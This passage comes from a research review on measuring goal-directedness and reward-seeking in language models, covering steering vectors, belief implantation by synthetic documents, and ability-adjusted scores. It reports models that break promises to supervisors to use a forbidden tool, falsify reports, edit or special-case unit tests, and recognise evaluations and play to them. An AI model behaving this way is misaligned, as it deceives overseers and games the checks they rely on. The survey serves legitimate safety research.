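If two groups have means of −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4 and very little overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and heavy overlap. Higher d′ values went with larger effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Researchers can calculate both predictors before steering anything and use them to identify vectors that may be unreliable.

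Braun tried seven kinds of training prompts, including some with instructions and worked examples, and none was consistently better. The thesis concludes that a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents some behaviors. On that interpretation, when steering shifts the model's response to an input the wrong way, it is a sign of a poor vector rather than evidence that the model has the opposite goal in that situation.

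A steering vector's mean effect should be reported with its spread. Suppose one vector raises the log-odds by 1 on every input, while another raises them by 2 on two thirds of inputs and lowers them by 1 on the rest. Both have a mean effect of 1, but their standard deviations are 0 and 1.41. The difference is even clearer in the share of inputs that move the wrong way, which is 0% for the first vector and 33% for the second.

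The preference vector in Gemma appears to be much more reliable than most of these. If the probability of choosing the steered task is 0.99 across all pairs, steering can have failed on very few of them. This reliability may be due to the larger model, how Gilg and colleagues trained the vector, or their choice to steer the words of each task separately.

### Steered and unsteered behavior

Even a large and reliable steering effect doesn't show that a direction governs a model's behavior without steering. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, studied persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Researchers also use these vectors to track changes during training. The study tested 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and used gpt-oss-20b to rate how strongly the responses showed each trait, from 0 to 100.

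All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were already strong without steering, which raised their ratings by an average of only 3.8 points in one model and 2.4 in the other. Steering most increased traits the models don't show by default, including hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. Ranking traits by their steering effect would therefore put some of the models' most characteristic behavior near the bottom. Part of this contrast is due to the scale, since a trait rated 95 can gain at most 5 points.

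A push of 6% is also fairly large for a single direction in Gemma. Gemma's activation vectors contain 5,376 numbers, and a vector's typical component along a random direction is about 1.4% of its length (1/√5376). How far tasks naturally differ along the preference vector is what matters for ordinary choices, and comparing the push with the whole activation norm doesn't show this.

When Gilg and colleagues projected the preference vector out of Gemma's activations, the model made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23. Removing random directions changed more choices, with agreement between 75% and 96%. This doesn't show that random directions matter more, because the researchers matched the lengths of the directions but not the size of the component that each removal deleted.

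Removing the preference vector probably had little effect because other parts of the activations carry much of the same information. After the researchers deleted the vector, a newly trained probe could still predict utilities almost as well on similar tasks, though it no longer generalized across topics. The vector can therefore control Gemma's choices without being necessary for them.

Gilg and colleagues got closer to Gemma's ordinary process by transplanting activations the model had produced itself. They showed it the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations at the end-of-turn marker into the original run. This reversed the choice in 57% of cases. In a smaller test, the rate was about 84% with the same tasks and 31% when the activations came from a run with unrelated tasks, so the activations partly encode which position to choose.

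These results suggest that Gemma's choices normally pass through the activations at that marker, but the transplant copies every direction at once. Copying only the component along the preference vector would show how much that component contributes at its natural values.

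## Changing what a model believes is rewarded

A language model trained by reinforcement learning might learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Both goals produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what users want. Researchers separated two such goals in the maze agent by moving the cheese, and they can do the same with a language model by changing what it believes the grader rewards.

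Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define a model as more reward-seeking the more its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so a model that earns high reward without any notion of a grader does not count. The definition covers models that want approval, whether for its own sake or for some other purpose, such as avoiding retraining. It applies only to a specified set of inputs, because a model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

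### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The method uses synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented documents that treat some claim as true. The documents here include memos, news articles and academic papers about what an authority prefers. They never show an AI acting on the preference, because the model might then imitate that behavior.

Most of the tests used three harmless choices of Python style: building a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or a loop, putting text in double or single quotes, and handling errors or letting the program stop when one occurs. The researchers compared four authorities: the grader, users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law. They included EU law as a control because they expected it to matter least.

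Suppose the grader's rival is the users and the feature is double quotes. The researchers finetune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes. They finetune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy reads about 4,600 documents on each authority, matched in total length. Both copies then get coding tasks that don't mention anyone's preferences, and the researchers count how often each copy uses double quotes. The gap for a feature f is:

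gap = log-odds of R(grader wants f, rival doesn't) − log-odds of R(rival wants f, grader doesn't)

R is the share of valid answers that have the feature. If the rates are 80% and 50%, the gap in log-odds is 1.39 − 0 = 1.39 in the grader's favor. To avoid infinite values, the researchers add one imaginary answer with the feature and one without, so a feature that appears in 100 of 100 answers gets a rate of 101/102 and log-odds of 4.62.

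Swapping the grader's and users' preferences cancels out the model's own preference. Suppose the model's log-odds of using double quotes start at b, the grader's preference moves them by g, and the users' preference moves them by u. The first copy is then at b + g − u and the second at b − g + u, so the gap is 2(g − u). The gap therefore measures the grader's influence relative to the users', and a gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both or that it follows both equally.

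### Why the grader needs a rival

Højmark and colleagues first tried documents about a single authority. They tested this version on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property, in this case serving a particular authority. Behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test couldn't identify which authority each model served.

The models' reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had read that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer. A model that cares only about users could similarly infer from the grader's rewards that users like comprehensions. Documents saying that users want the opposite are meant to block this inference.

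### Models with a known goal

The researchers made three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. For each, they prompted the model to favor one authority in tasks with conflicting requests and kept the runs in which it did. They rewrote the reasoning in those runs to present this as the model's own aim, and trained the model on the edited runs. In new tasks of the same kind, the grader-serving, user-serving and leadership-serving models favored the authority they were trained to serve 67%, 72% and 70% of the time, respectively.

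On short Python tasks, the two-authority method identified the right authority for all three models. For example, the grader-serving model's rate of comprehensions was 81 percentage points higher when the grader wanted them and users didn't than in the reverse case. On three other coding evaluations, the method identified the right authority for the grader-serving and leadership-serving models, but the user-serving model scored as slightly grader-serving in all three evaluations.

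Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model organism rather than the method. They note that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and that training moved the gap toward users on all four evaluations. This is good evidence that the method detected the change. They also argue that the user-serving model learned its goal least well, but the evidence is mixed. When asked directly whom it served, the user-serving model named its own authority 82% of the time, compared with 99% for the grader-serving model and 94% for the leadership-serving one. But in the held-out tasks, it followed its authority as often as the others followed theirs. The sign of a gap therefore doesn't reliably show whom a model serves, and the change in the gap from the same starting model is more informative.

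### Four checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

They tested these copies on 14 coding evaluations, four of which they had also used for the model organisms. The other ten put the model in a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, and required it to write code. The researchers scored only the style of that code, not the model's decision.

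On average, the grader's gap over each of its three rivals grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gaps among users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The researchers calculated the probability that each gap had increased:

| Evaluation | Grader over users | Grader over leadership | Grader over EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
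| Promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The average doesn't show the differences between contexts. On ethical dilemmas, the grader's gap over users probably shrank. On the ten added evaluations, 20 of the 30 probabilities were above 0.95.

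A growing gap could mean that the grader gained influence or that its rivals lost it. The comparison with EU law favors the first explanation, because an invented EU rule about coding style probably had little influence to lose.

These probabilities account for the limited number of answers but not for random variation in finetuning, because the researchers trained only one copy for each setting. As a check, they ran one setting five times on a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The final rates ranged from 82% to 86%, a spread of 0.30 in log-odds. Independent runs might vary more, because any two of these five shared more than 80% of their documents. The results also come from a single reinforcement learning run, so another run might not show the same trend.

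### Keeping a promise

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and leadership that demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands completing the task at all costs.

In the test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task. It can get permission to use the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The researchers counted how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

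| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Each rate comes from about 300 runs, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.35 for the early gap and 0.5 for the late one. The difference between the checkpoints is much larger than either margin, and it also appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

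The early checkpoint broke its promise more often before finetuning than after finetuning in either condition. A reader who saw only the 40% figure might therefore conclude that the model became more honest after learning that the grader rewards completion at all costs. The researchers suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more salient simply by discussing it so much.

The log-odds for the early checkpoint are −0.41 and −1.15, with a midpoint of −0.78. On this explanation, the documents' general push toward honesty lowered the midpoint, and the belief about the grader moved the two copies 0.37 above and below it. If the general push is the same size in both copies, it cancels out when we take the difference between them. Comparing one finetuned copy with the original model would have mixed the two effects and given the wrong sign.

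For the late checkpoint, the 87% rate was close to the rate before finetuning. The grader's influence may have offset the general shift toward honesty. The model may also have assumed already that its grader rewarded finished tasks, in which case those documents added little new information.

In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model recalls that leadership forbids breaking commitments, reasons that the grader will run unit tests, and decides to make the promise and break it. The researchers selected this example, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

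### Models trained to cheat

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the grading to score well without doing the task as intended. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models with reinforcement learning on coding problems scored by unit tests. Both learned to edit the test files. If they learned only this trick, a belief about how the grader scores lists should not affect them much.

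Højmark and colleagues compared each reward hacker with the model it came from by how often each used comprehensions in short Python tasks. Averaged over the three rivals, the gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so both models seem to have learned something broader than a specific way to cheat.

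Redwood had also formed the impression that its gpt-oss-120b model adopted reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly, which matches the larger rise. This is only mild support because there are just two models. Kimi's small gap may also be due to the documents, which described OpenAI's grader and leadership and so were less relevant to another company's model. The rise within each family is therefore easier to interpret than the difference between 86 and 15.

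### Memory and side effects

All four o3 checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when the researchers asked about the documents directly, so better memory of the documents does not explain a larger gap at later checkpoints. The later checkpoints did bring up the documents more often while coding. Among the longest fifth of reasoning traces on the ten added evaluations, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%.

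Højmark and colleagues therefore recalculated the gaps using only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference from the documents. The grader's average gap still grew against every rival, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each added evaluation, and only seven or eight of the 14 evaluations had enough data to compare. The filter may also remove part of what the researchers want to measure, because a model that cares more about its grader might think about the grader more often.

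The reasoning also hardly ever mentioned what users or leadership wanted, or what EU law required. A model that remembers only the grader's preference isn't knowingly choosing the grader over users. It might assume that users agree with the grader, which is the belief transfer that the rival was supposed to prevent. The filter doesn't rule this out, because it accepts answers that recall only one authority. Models can use information without mentioning it, so the rival's preference may still have had some effect. Analyzing only the answers that recall both preferences would test this more directly, if there were enough of them.

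The goal itself can affect recall. The leadership-serving model organism was trained on documents saying that EU law calls for comprehensions and leadership wants loops. When asked about EU law, it gave the right answer only 27% of the time. After training on the same EU documents alone, it was right every time. In the first case, it sometimes recalled both preferences in its reasoning and then gave the leadership's preference as the answer.

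Recall also depends on the task. In the test with the promise, Kimi K2.5 mentioned the documents' claims about error handling in only about 1% of answers and almost never used the style the documents promoted. A gap near zero can therefore mean either that the model doesn't care about its grader or that the task didn't prompt it to recall the information. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they acknowledge that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

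Finetuning can also weaken the goal under study. The three model organisms followed their own authority in 67% to 72% of the held-out tasks before finetuning on the documents, and in 37% to 46% afterward. They still favored it about three times as often as either alternative. The gpt-oss-120b reward hacker edited test files in 2% of runs after finetuning, the same rate as the ordinary model. It still got an impossible test to pass more often than the ordinary model (39% against 16%), mainly by writing code that made an exception for that test. The researchers did not compare the original and finetuned models on a wide range of other prompts.

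The researchers found no simple artifact in other checks. The upward trend remained when they used plain rates instead of log-odds, included garbled answers, or compared reasoning of similar length. Late checkpoints rated the documents as slightly less realistic, but by similar amounts for all four authorities. A mostly untested explanation is that, as a model becomes a better programmer, it may associate coding tasks more with graders than with users or executives. The researchers suggest pitting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code, but they have not done this.

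It is also unclear how deeply models absorb such beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find flaws. This did not protect the model from emergent misalignment, in which learning to reward-hack leads to broader misbehavior. The training put a marker before each document and mixed the documents with ordinary text, two practices that Højmark and colleagues had dropped to make the beliefs more influential. Changing a model's use of quotation marks may also require a shallower belief than changing what it learns from cheating.

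### Telling the model in the prompt

Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less compute than training dozens of copies. Højmark and colleagues tried this by adding a note to each coding task saying that the grader wanted one style and a rival wanted the other, then swapping the preferences as before. When they had instructed the model to serve a particular authority, this version of the test correctly identified that authority. In the same test, both the early and late o3 checkpoints favored the grader.

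But the prompt version did not show the increase between checkpoints. With the note in the user's message, the gap over users rose from 56 to 69 points, while the gap over leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the note in either of two other parts of the prompt, the gaps were larger at the early checkpoint.

The researchers' main explanation is that models recognize the note as a test and respond to what they think the tester wants. The result was fragile in GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model. With the note in the user's message, its gaps over the two rivals were 19 and 40 points in the grader's favor. Adding one line labeling the task "subtle_bug", which encourages models to think about what a task is testing, changed the gaps to −9 and −5.

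Recent models often suspect that they are in a test. In a June 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos 5, the AI company Anthropic wrote that recent models can easily distinguish many of the company's evaluations from at least some kinds of real use. In one evaluation, an automatic system was due to dispense ten times the normal dose of a drug. In its reasoning, the model called this a "classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out which response would be scored as correct. Recognizing tests is a problem for any measure based on behavior, because a model may act differently in a test than in ordinary use.

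A model's suspicion that it is being tested is hard to measure. In the same report, Anthropic compared three measures: probes on the model's activations, a tool that translates activations into text, and follow-up questions to the model. All three showed high rates of test recognition but correlated only weakly with one another. Suppressing one related direction in the activations made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Suppressing unrelated directions also changed how much the model misbehaved, so some of the increase may come from steering in general.

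Test recognition doesn't fully explain why the two versions of the experiment disagree about o3. The o3 checkpoints rarely said they recognized a test of preferences and then chose against the grader. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps in the prompt version. Højmark and colleagues trust the document version partly because they already expected reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking, but that expectation isn't independent evidence. The reward hackers are stronger support for the document version, because their training gives a separate reason to expect a larger gap. Running the prompt version on those models would compare the two methods more fairly.

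The document version avoids an obvious cue in the prompt, but a model could still realize that someone had implanted its beliefs. The researchers scanned about 80,000 answers for signs of this and found one in which the model wondered whether the information might be a red herring. The scan could find only doubts that a model put into words, and more capable models may be harder to fool. Such scans may also become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested unreleased models and, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports signs that several properties monitoring depends on are weakening.

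### Steering against the idea of a grader

Researchers can also edit a model's activations to change its information about grading. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering against a representation of the grader lowers training reward. The original experiment supports this, but the effect was narrow.

Anthropic compared activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" with activations at the end of versions that mentioned training and grading. In one version the assistant would be graded, and in two it was exploiting an AI judge. The researchers then steered the model away from each idea, at a strength low enough to leave its writing quality almost unchanged. As a control, they steered with the difference in activations between two sentences about a train.

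The researchers ran the test in coding environments where they thought the model was most likely to exploit an AI grader. Steering against grader awareness lowered the model's behavioral reward, and the most specific of the three vectors lowered it the most. It also made the model less likely to present minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its good conduct, or announce that it had followed the user's instructions. They saw little change in how the model solved the problems.

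The experiment shows that a representation of grading influences some rewarded behavior, but it doesn't show how strongly the model pursues reward. Steering may have made the model less aware of its grader without changing how strongly it pursues the grader's approval. The researchers also ran it on another version of the model, which they say differs from the final Claude Mythos 5 in important ways.

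The forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a similar experiment with broader effects. Steering a model away from the idea of automated grading made it more likely to play a game fairly. In tasks with a flawed grading instruction, it also made the model more likely to give a better answer that would score lower. Steering toward the idea made the model think about cheating more, but not cheat more. With strong steering away from the idea, the model often reinterpreted the game, so its fairer play doesn't necessarily show a weaker drive to score well.

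Anthropic found that grader awareness increased over training in the environments most open to exploitation but was low when the company's staff used the model for coding. Measurements in those environments could therefore overstate the grader's influence in ordinary use. Awareness was also not the only cause of the model's habits. When researchers edited training prompts to look more like ordinary use, the habits became less common and reward fell, but awareness decreased only modestly.

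## Telling a weak goal from a weak ability

An agent's success rate depends on both its goal and its ability. Suppose one mouse heads for the cheese in every maze but gets lost in 40% of them, while another heads for the cheese in 60% of mazes and never gets lost. Both reach the cheese 60% of the time. If further training fixed every navigation mistake, the first mouse would reach the cheese every time and the second would still reach it 60% of the time. We therefore can't predict from the success rate alone how often a mouse will reach the cheese once it stops getting lost.

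The maze agent's first move at a fork helps distinguish a weak goal from a weak ability, but many tasks have no fork, so researchers have looked for more general methods.

### Predicting actions from a goal

One remedy is to measure how much a goal helps to predict an agent's actions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their version maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They write the goal as a utility function and model agents that pursue it more or less reliably. For a single decision, such an agent takes action d in situation s with a probability proportional to:

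exp(β × expected utility of d in s)

If β is 0, the agent acts at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it takes the best action, and if β is negative it favors the worst one. Of all policies that earn a given average utility, this one is the most random (it has the "maximum entropy"), so it assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. MEG is the margin by which the best of these models beats a random guess:

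MEG = max over β of the average of [ ln π_β(d|s) − ln(1/n) ]

Here π_β(d|s) is the model's probability for the action the agent took, and n is the number of available actions. The average is over the situations the agent encounters. When a task involves several decisions, their terms add up.

Suppose there is cheese to the left or right of a mouse, with a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it, and the mouse goes toward it 90% of the time. The best-fitting β is 1.10, which gives a 90% probability of going toward the cheese. The model's average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.693 for a random guess. The difference is 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

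| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time scores as high as one that seeks it 90% of the time, because the utility function predicts both equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives worse-than-random agents a negative score.

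MEG doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function, because doubling every utility halves the best-fitting β and leaves the predictions unchanged. If β were fixed at 1, a mouse that always got the cheese would have an average log-probability of −0.13 under the original utilities and −0.018 under the doubled ones, although the goal is the same. MEG is zero for any outcome that the agent can't affect. Its maximum is ln n for a decision with n options, so ten two-way choices can give up to 6.9 nats, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions and options the task has.

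MEG does not separate a weak goal from a weak ability, however. The best-fitting β is the one at which the model agent would earn the same average utility as the real agent. So in a given environment, two agents with the same average utility get the same score for a known utility function. If utility depends only on getting the cheese, the mouse that gets lost and the mouse that often doesn't try have the same MEG, provided they get the cheese equally often.

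MacDermott and colleagues had an agent cross a small grid beside a cliff, in a wind that sometimes blew it off course. As they raised the share of random moves from 10% to 90%, the agent's MEG score for the task's reward fell toward zero. They recommend reading the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, so a low score does not show that the agent lacks one.

### Performance relative to ability

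Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with ability directly by measuring it first. They define goal-directedness as:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

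The tasks use three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Towers average 15 cm if the blocks are chosen at random and 17.5 cm if they are chosen perfectly. If a model can measure well enough to average 17 cm but averages 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of the 2 cm it could have gained, so its goal-directedness (GD) is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that also averages 16.5 cm, but can't measure well enough to do better, has a GD of 1.

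| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Also build the towers, despite distractions and randomly altered actions | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
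| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights | All of the above |

A measurement has random noise of about 10% of the block's height, and the model may repeat it any number of times. To estimate the ceiling for Information Gathering, the researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices. In each, they added errors drawn from this record to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the resulting tower's true height.

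Most of the eight models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, performed worse than their abilities allowed on at least some tasks, especially those that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to performing as well as their abilities allowed.

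The GD scores differed from task performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD because they did about as well as expected from their separate abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when tested on that alone, but no better than the other models at the full task, so their GD was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that GD measures something stable about a model.

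A low GD could still mean that a model lacks the ability to combine the steps. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although three of the tasks needed a hint that a first guess might not be the best. To test whether long conversations were the cause, they also led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length did not fully explain the low GD.

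Encouragement is another useful test, because it doesn't make a model more capable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its abilities allowed.

The method can also overestimate GD if a model makes little effort on the separate tests too, because its estimated ceiling will be too low. And a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is indifferent to the goal. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which conflicts with taking a tenth measurement. GD covers only the goal stated in the prompt, so it would need adapting to measure an unstated one.

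These scores are from March and April 2025 and are weak evidence about current models. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The two best models fell short of their ceilings by no more than the margin of error, so the tasks may be too easy to tell stronger models apart.

The GD formula also assumes that more use of an ability is always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* drops this assumption and models success as most likely when a propensity lies within an "ideal band". Propensities estimated this way on one benchmark predicted behavior on tasks not used in the estimate. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* gives the example of a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, which matters on tests where half the questions have no answer in the provided passage. A model that answers too readily gets those questions wrong however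 well it reads.

### A useless key

Another way to deal with ability is to keep a task's difficulty constant and change something else. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw a grid as text and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, one move at a time. Larger grids and denser walls made it less accurate.

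The researchers showed the model the whole grid because hidden squares caused failures that were hard to interpret. On partly hidden grids, even the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking kept retracing its steps and moving toward known dead ends.

They then reflected, rotated or transposed 300 grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes affects the length of the shortest path. They compared each altered grid with its original and found no significant differences in success rate or accuracy (p-values from 0.18 to 0.95). An agent trained like the cheese-seeking mouse could fail such a test, because a rotation can move the goal away from the corner the agent tends to go to.

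However, the test compares averages, so it can miss a bias toward one corner. If the starts and goals were already spread evenly over the grids, such a bias would help on as many grids before a rotation as after it, and the average difference would be about zero. It would be better to measure the typical size of the difference within each pair and compare it with the difference between two sets of runs on the same grid.

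In other grids, the researchers added a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. In a third design, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

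Each figure needs its own baseline. The baseline for the 17% is how often the model crosses the same square when no key is there. For the 75%, it is the share of wrong moves that would lead toward the key by chance, which depends on the layout. In a corridor with the goal to the right and the key to the left, every step in the wrong direction goes toward the key. Wrong moves were also rare in these runs, about 3% of all moves.

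The two-path design is the most informative because both paths are equally long, so differences in ability should matter less. The model took the path with the key in 67.3% of about 100 runs, more than three standard errors above the 50% expected if it otherwise chose each path equally often. But if it would have taken that path 60% of the time anyway, the key's effect in log-odds would be 0.32 instead of 0.72. Arghal and colleagues ran the same grids without the key, which could settle this, but they report only the success rate and accuracy for those runs, not how often the model took that path. The success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

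Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The model may instead have mistakenly believed that it needed the key to reach the goal. The prompt explained that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door, and the model may have misread this as a general instruction. Repeating the test with a note that the key is useless would help distinguish attraction to keys from misunderstanding.

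### The model's own map

A wrong move can be sensible if the agent is mistaken about where things are. Judging its moves against its own map is therefore fairer than using the true map, because it avoids mistaking a false belief for a weak goal.

Arghal and colleagues tried to recover such a map from GPT-OSS-20B. They took activations from just before the model began its reasoning and trained probes to predict whether a given square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small neural network was right about 70% to 76% of the time, while a linear probe was right only 39% of the time in one comparison. In the recovered maps, the agent and the goal were usually within two squares of their true positions, but the walls were often wrong.

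The researchers then worked out the best moves on each recovered map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the recovered map. Some of these matches would occur by chance. One or two of the four directions usually shorten the path, so roughly a quarter to a half of the model's mistakes would be right even on an unrelated map. The rate was 82% to 88% in fairly open grids, far above chance, but only 37% in the densest mazes. False beliefs are therefore a plausible explanation for many mistakes in open grids and a weaker one in mazes.

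The recovered map is also only an estimate of what the model believes. The model's moves agreed with the true grid more often (about 87%) than with the recovered map (82.5%). Most of the moves that were wrong on the recovered map were right on the true grid, so the model apparently had information that the probe missed. Allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal raised agreement above the true grid's level, but it also automatically makes more moves count as right.

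The model may not use this map to choose its moves. The researchers copied in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once did. The information that guides the moves is probably spread over many layers, and the probe may have read a copy that has little influence on them.

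### Many goals fit the same behavior

Some researchers argue that better experiments cannot fully solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behavior as the result of a planner p acting on a reward function R:

π = p(R)

An observer sees only the policy π. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, any reward function fits any policy, because some planner turns that reward into that policy. A mouse that always goes to the cheese might love cheese and plan well, hate cheese and reliably choose the worst action by its own standards, or want nothing and move by reflex.

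Preferring the simplest explanation, as is usual, doesn't settle which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to the program, so the cheese-hater is about as simple as the cheese-lover. The reflex explanation is among the simplest because it needs little more than the policy. They conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as rational behavior, which observation alone can't provide. MEG relies on one such assumption, that agents choose better actions more often, and GD relies on another, that performance on the separate tests is the limit of a model's ability.

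The argument assumes that only the policy is visible, which is its weak point when applied to neural networks, because researchers can also look inside them. A network that computed a map, a target and a route would not be moving by reflex. Internal evidence helps less in telling an agent that wants cheese from one that hates cheese but reaches it by mistake, because the same circuit might fit both descriptions. Both imply the same actions for the current agent, but different actions once its planner improves, because a cheese-hater that stopped making mistakes would start to avoid the cheese.

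### Vague goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measurement needs a precise goal, but ordinary goals are imprecise. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and might want it now or later. Each added condition defines a different goal, and most behavior fits many of these goals.

When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in the cliff task from one square to four, MEG for the true reward fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of a goal. They also searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves. That function favored only the nearest target squares, and its MEG stayed high, so the best-fitting goal was narrower than the one the agent had been optimized for.

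Experiments can rule out some of these alternatives, for example by replacing the cheese with another piece. Internal evidence can also help by showing which features of the cheese a network responds to. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this, because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is a bigger problem for a universal goal detector than for studies of a single network. Reordering a network's neurons can completely change its list of weights without changing what it does, but this doesn't affect probes and edits within one network, where the order stays fixed.

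They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse might learn to look for something yellow, which in its usual surroundings is cheese. Internal evidence would help here because it could reveal the yellow detector, which researchers could confirm by offering the mouse a lemon.

Behavior gives little information in two further cases. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese and one that doesn't may both wander, and both have a MEG of zero. Zero is the right answer if MEG measures evidence of a goal, though Rajcic and Søgaard count it as a flaw. In the second case, two mice compete for the same cheese, and if one moves away from it, the other can't tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Modeling what each mouse thinks about the other's thinking quickly takes too much computation.

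Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, only a degree of fit between a formal model and a system. Their arguments show that behavior need not identify one true goal. But once researchers fix the goal, the contexts and the readout, an intervention's effect has a definite size that others can check.

### Different world models

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may fail to predict what the agent will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an agent would do in a new environment, assuming that it always does what it expects to work best and that its beliefs about its actions are correct in the environment where people have observed it.

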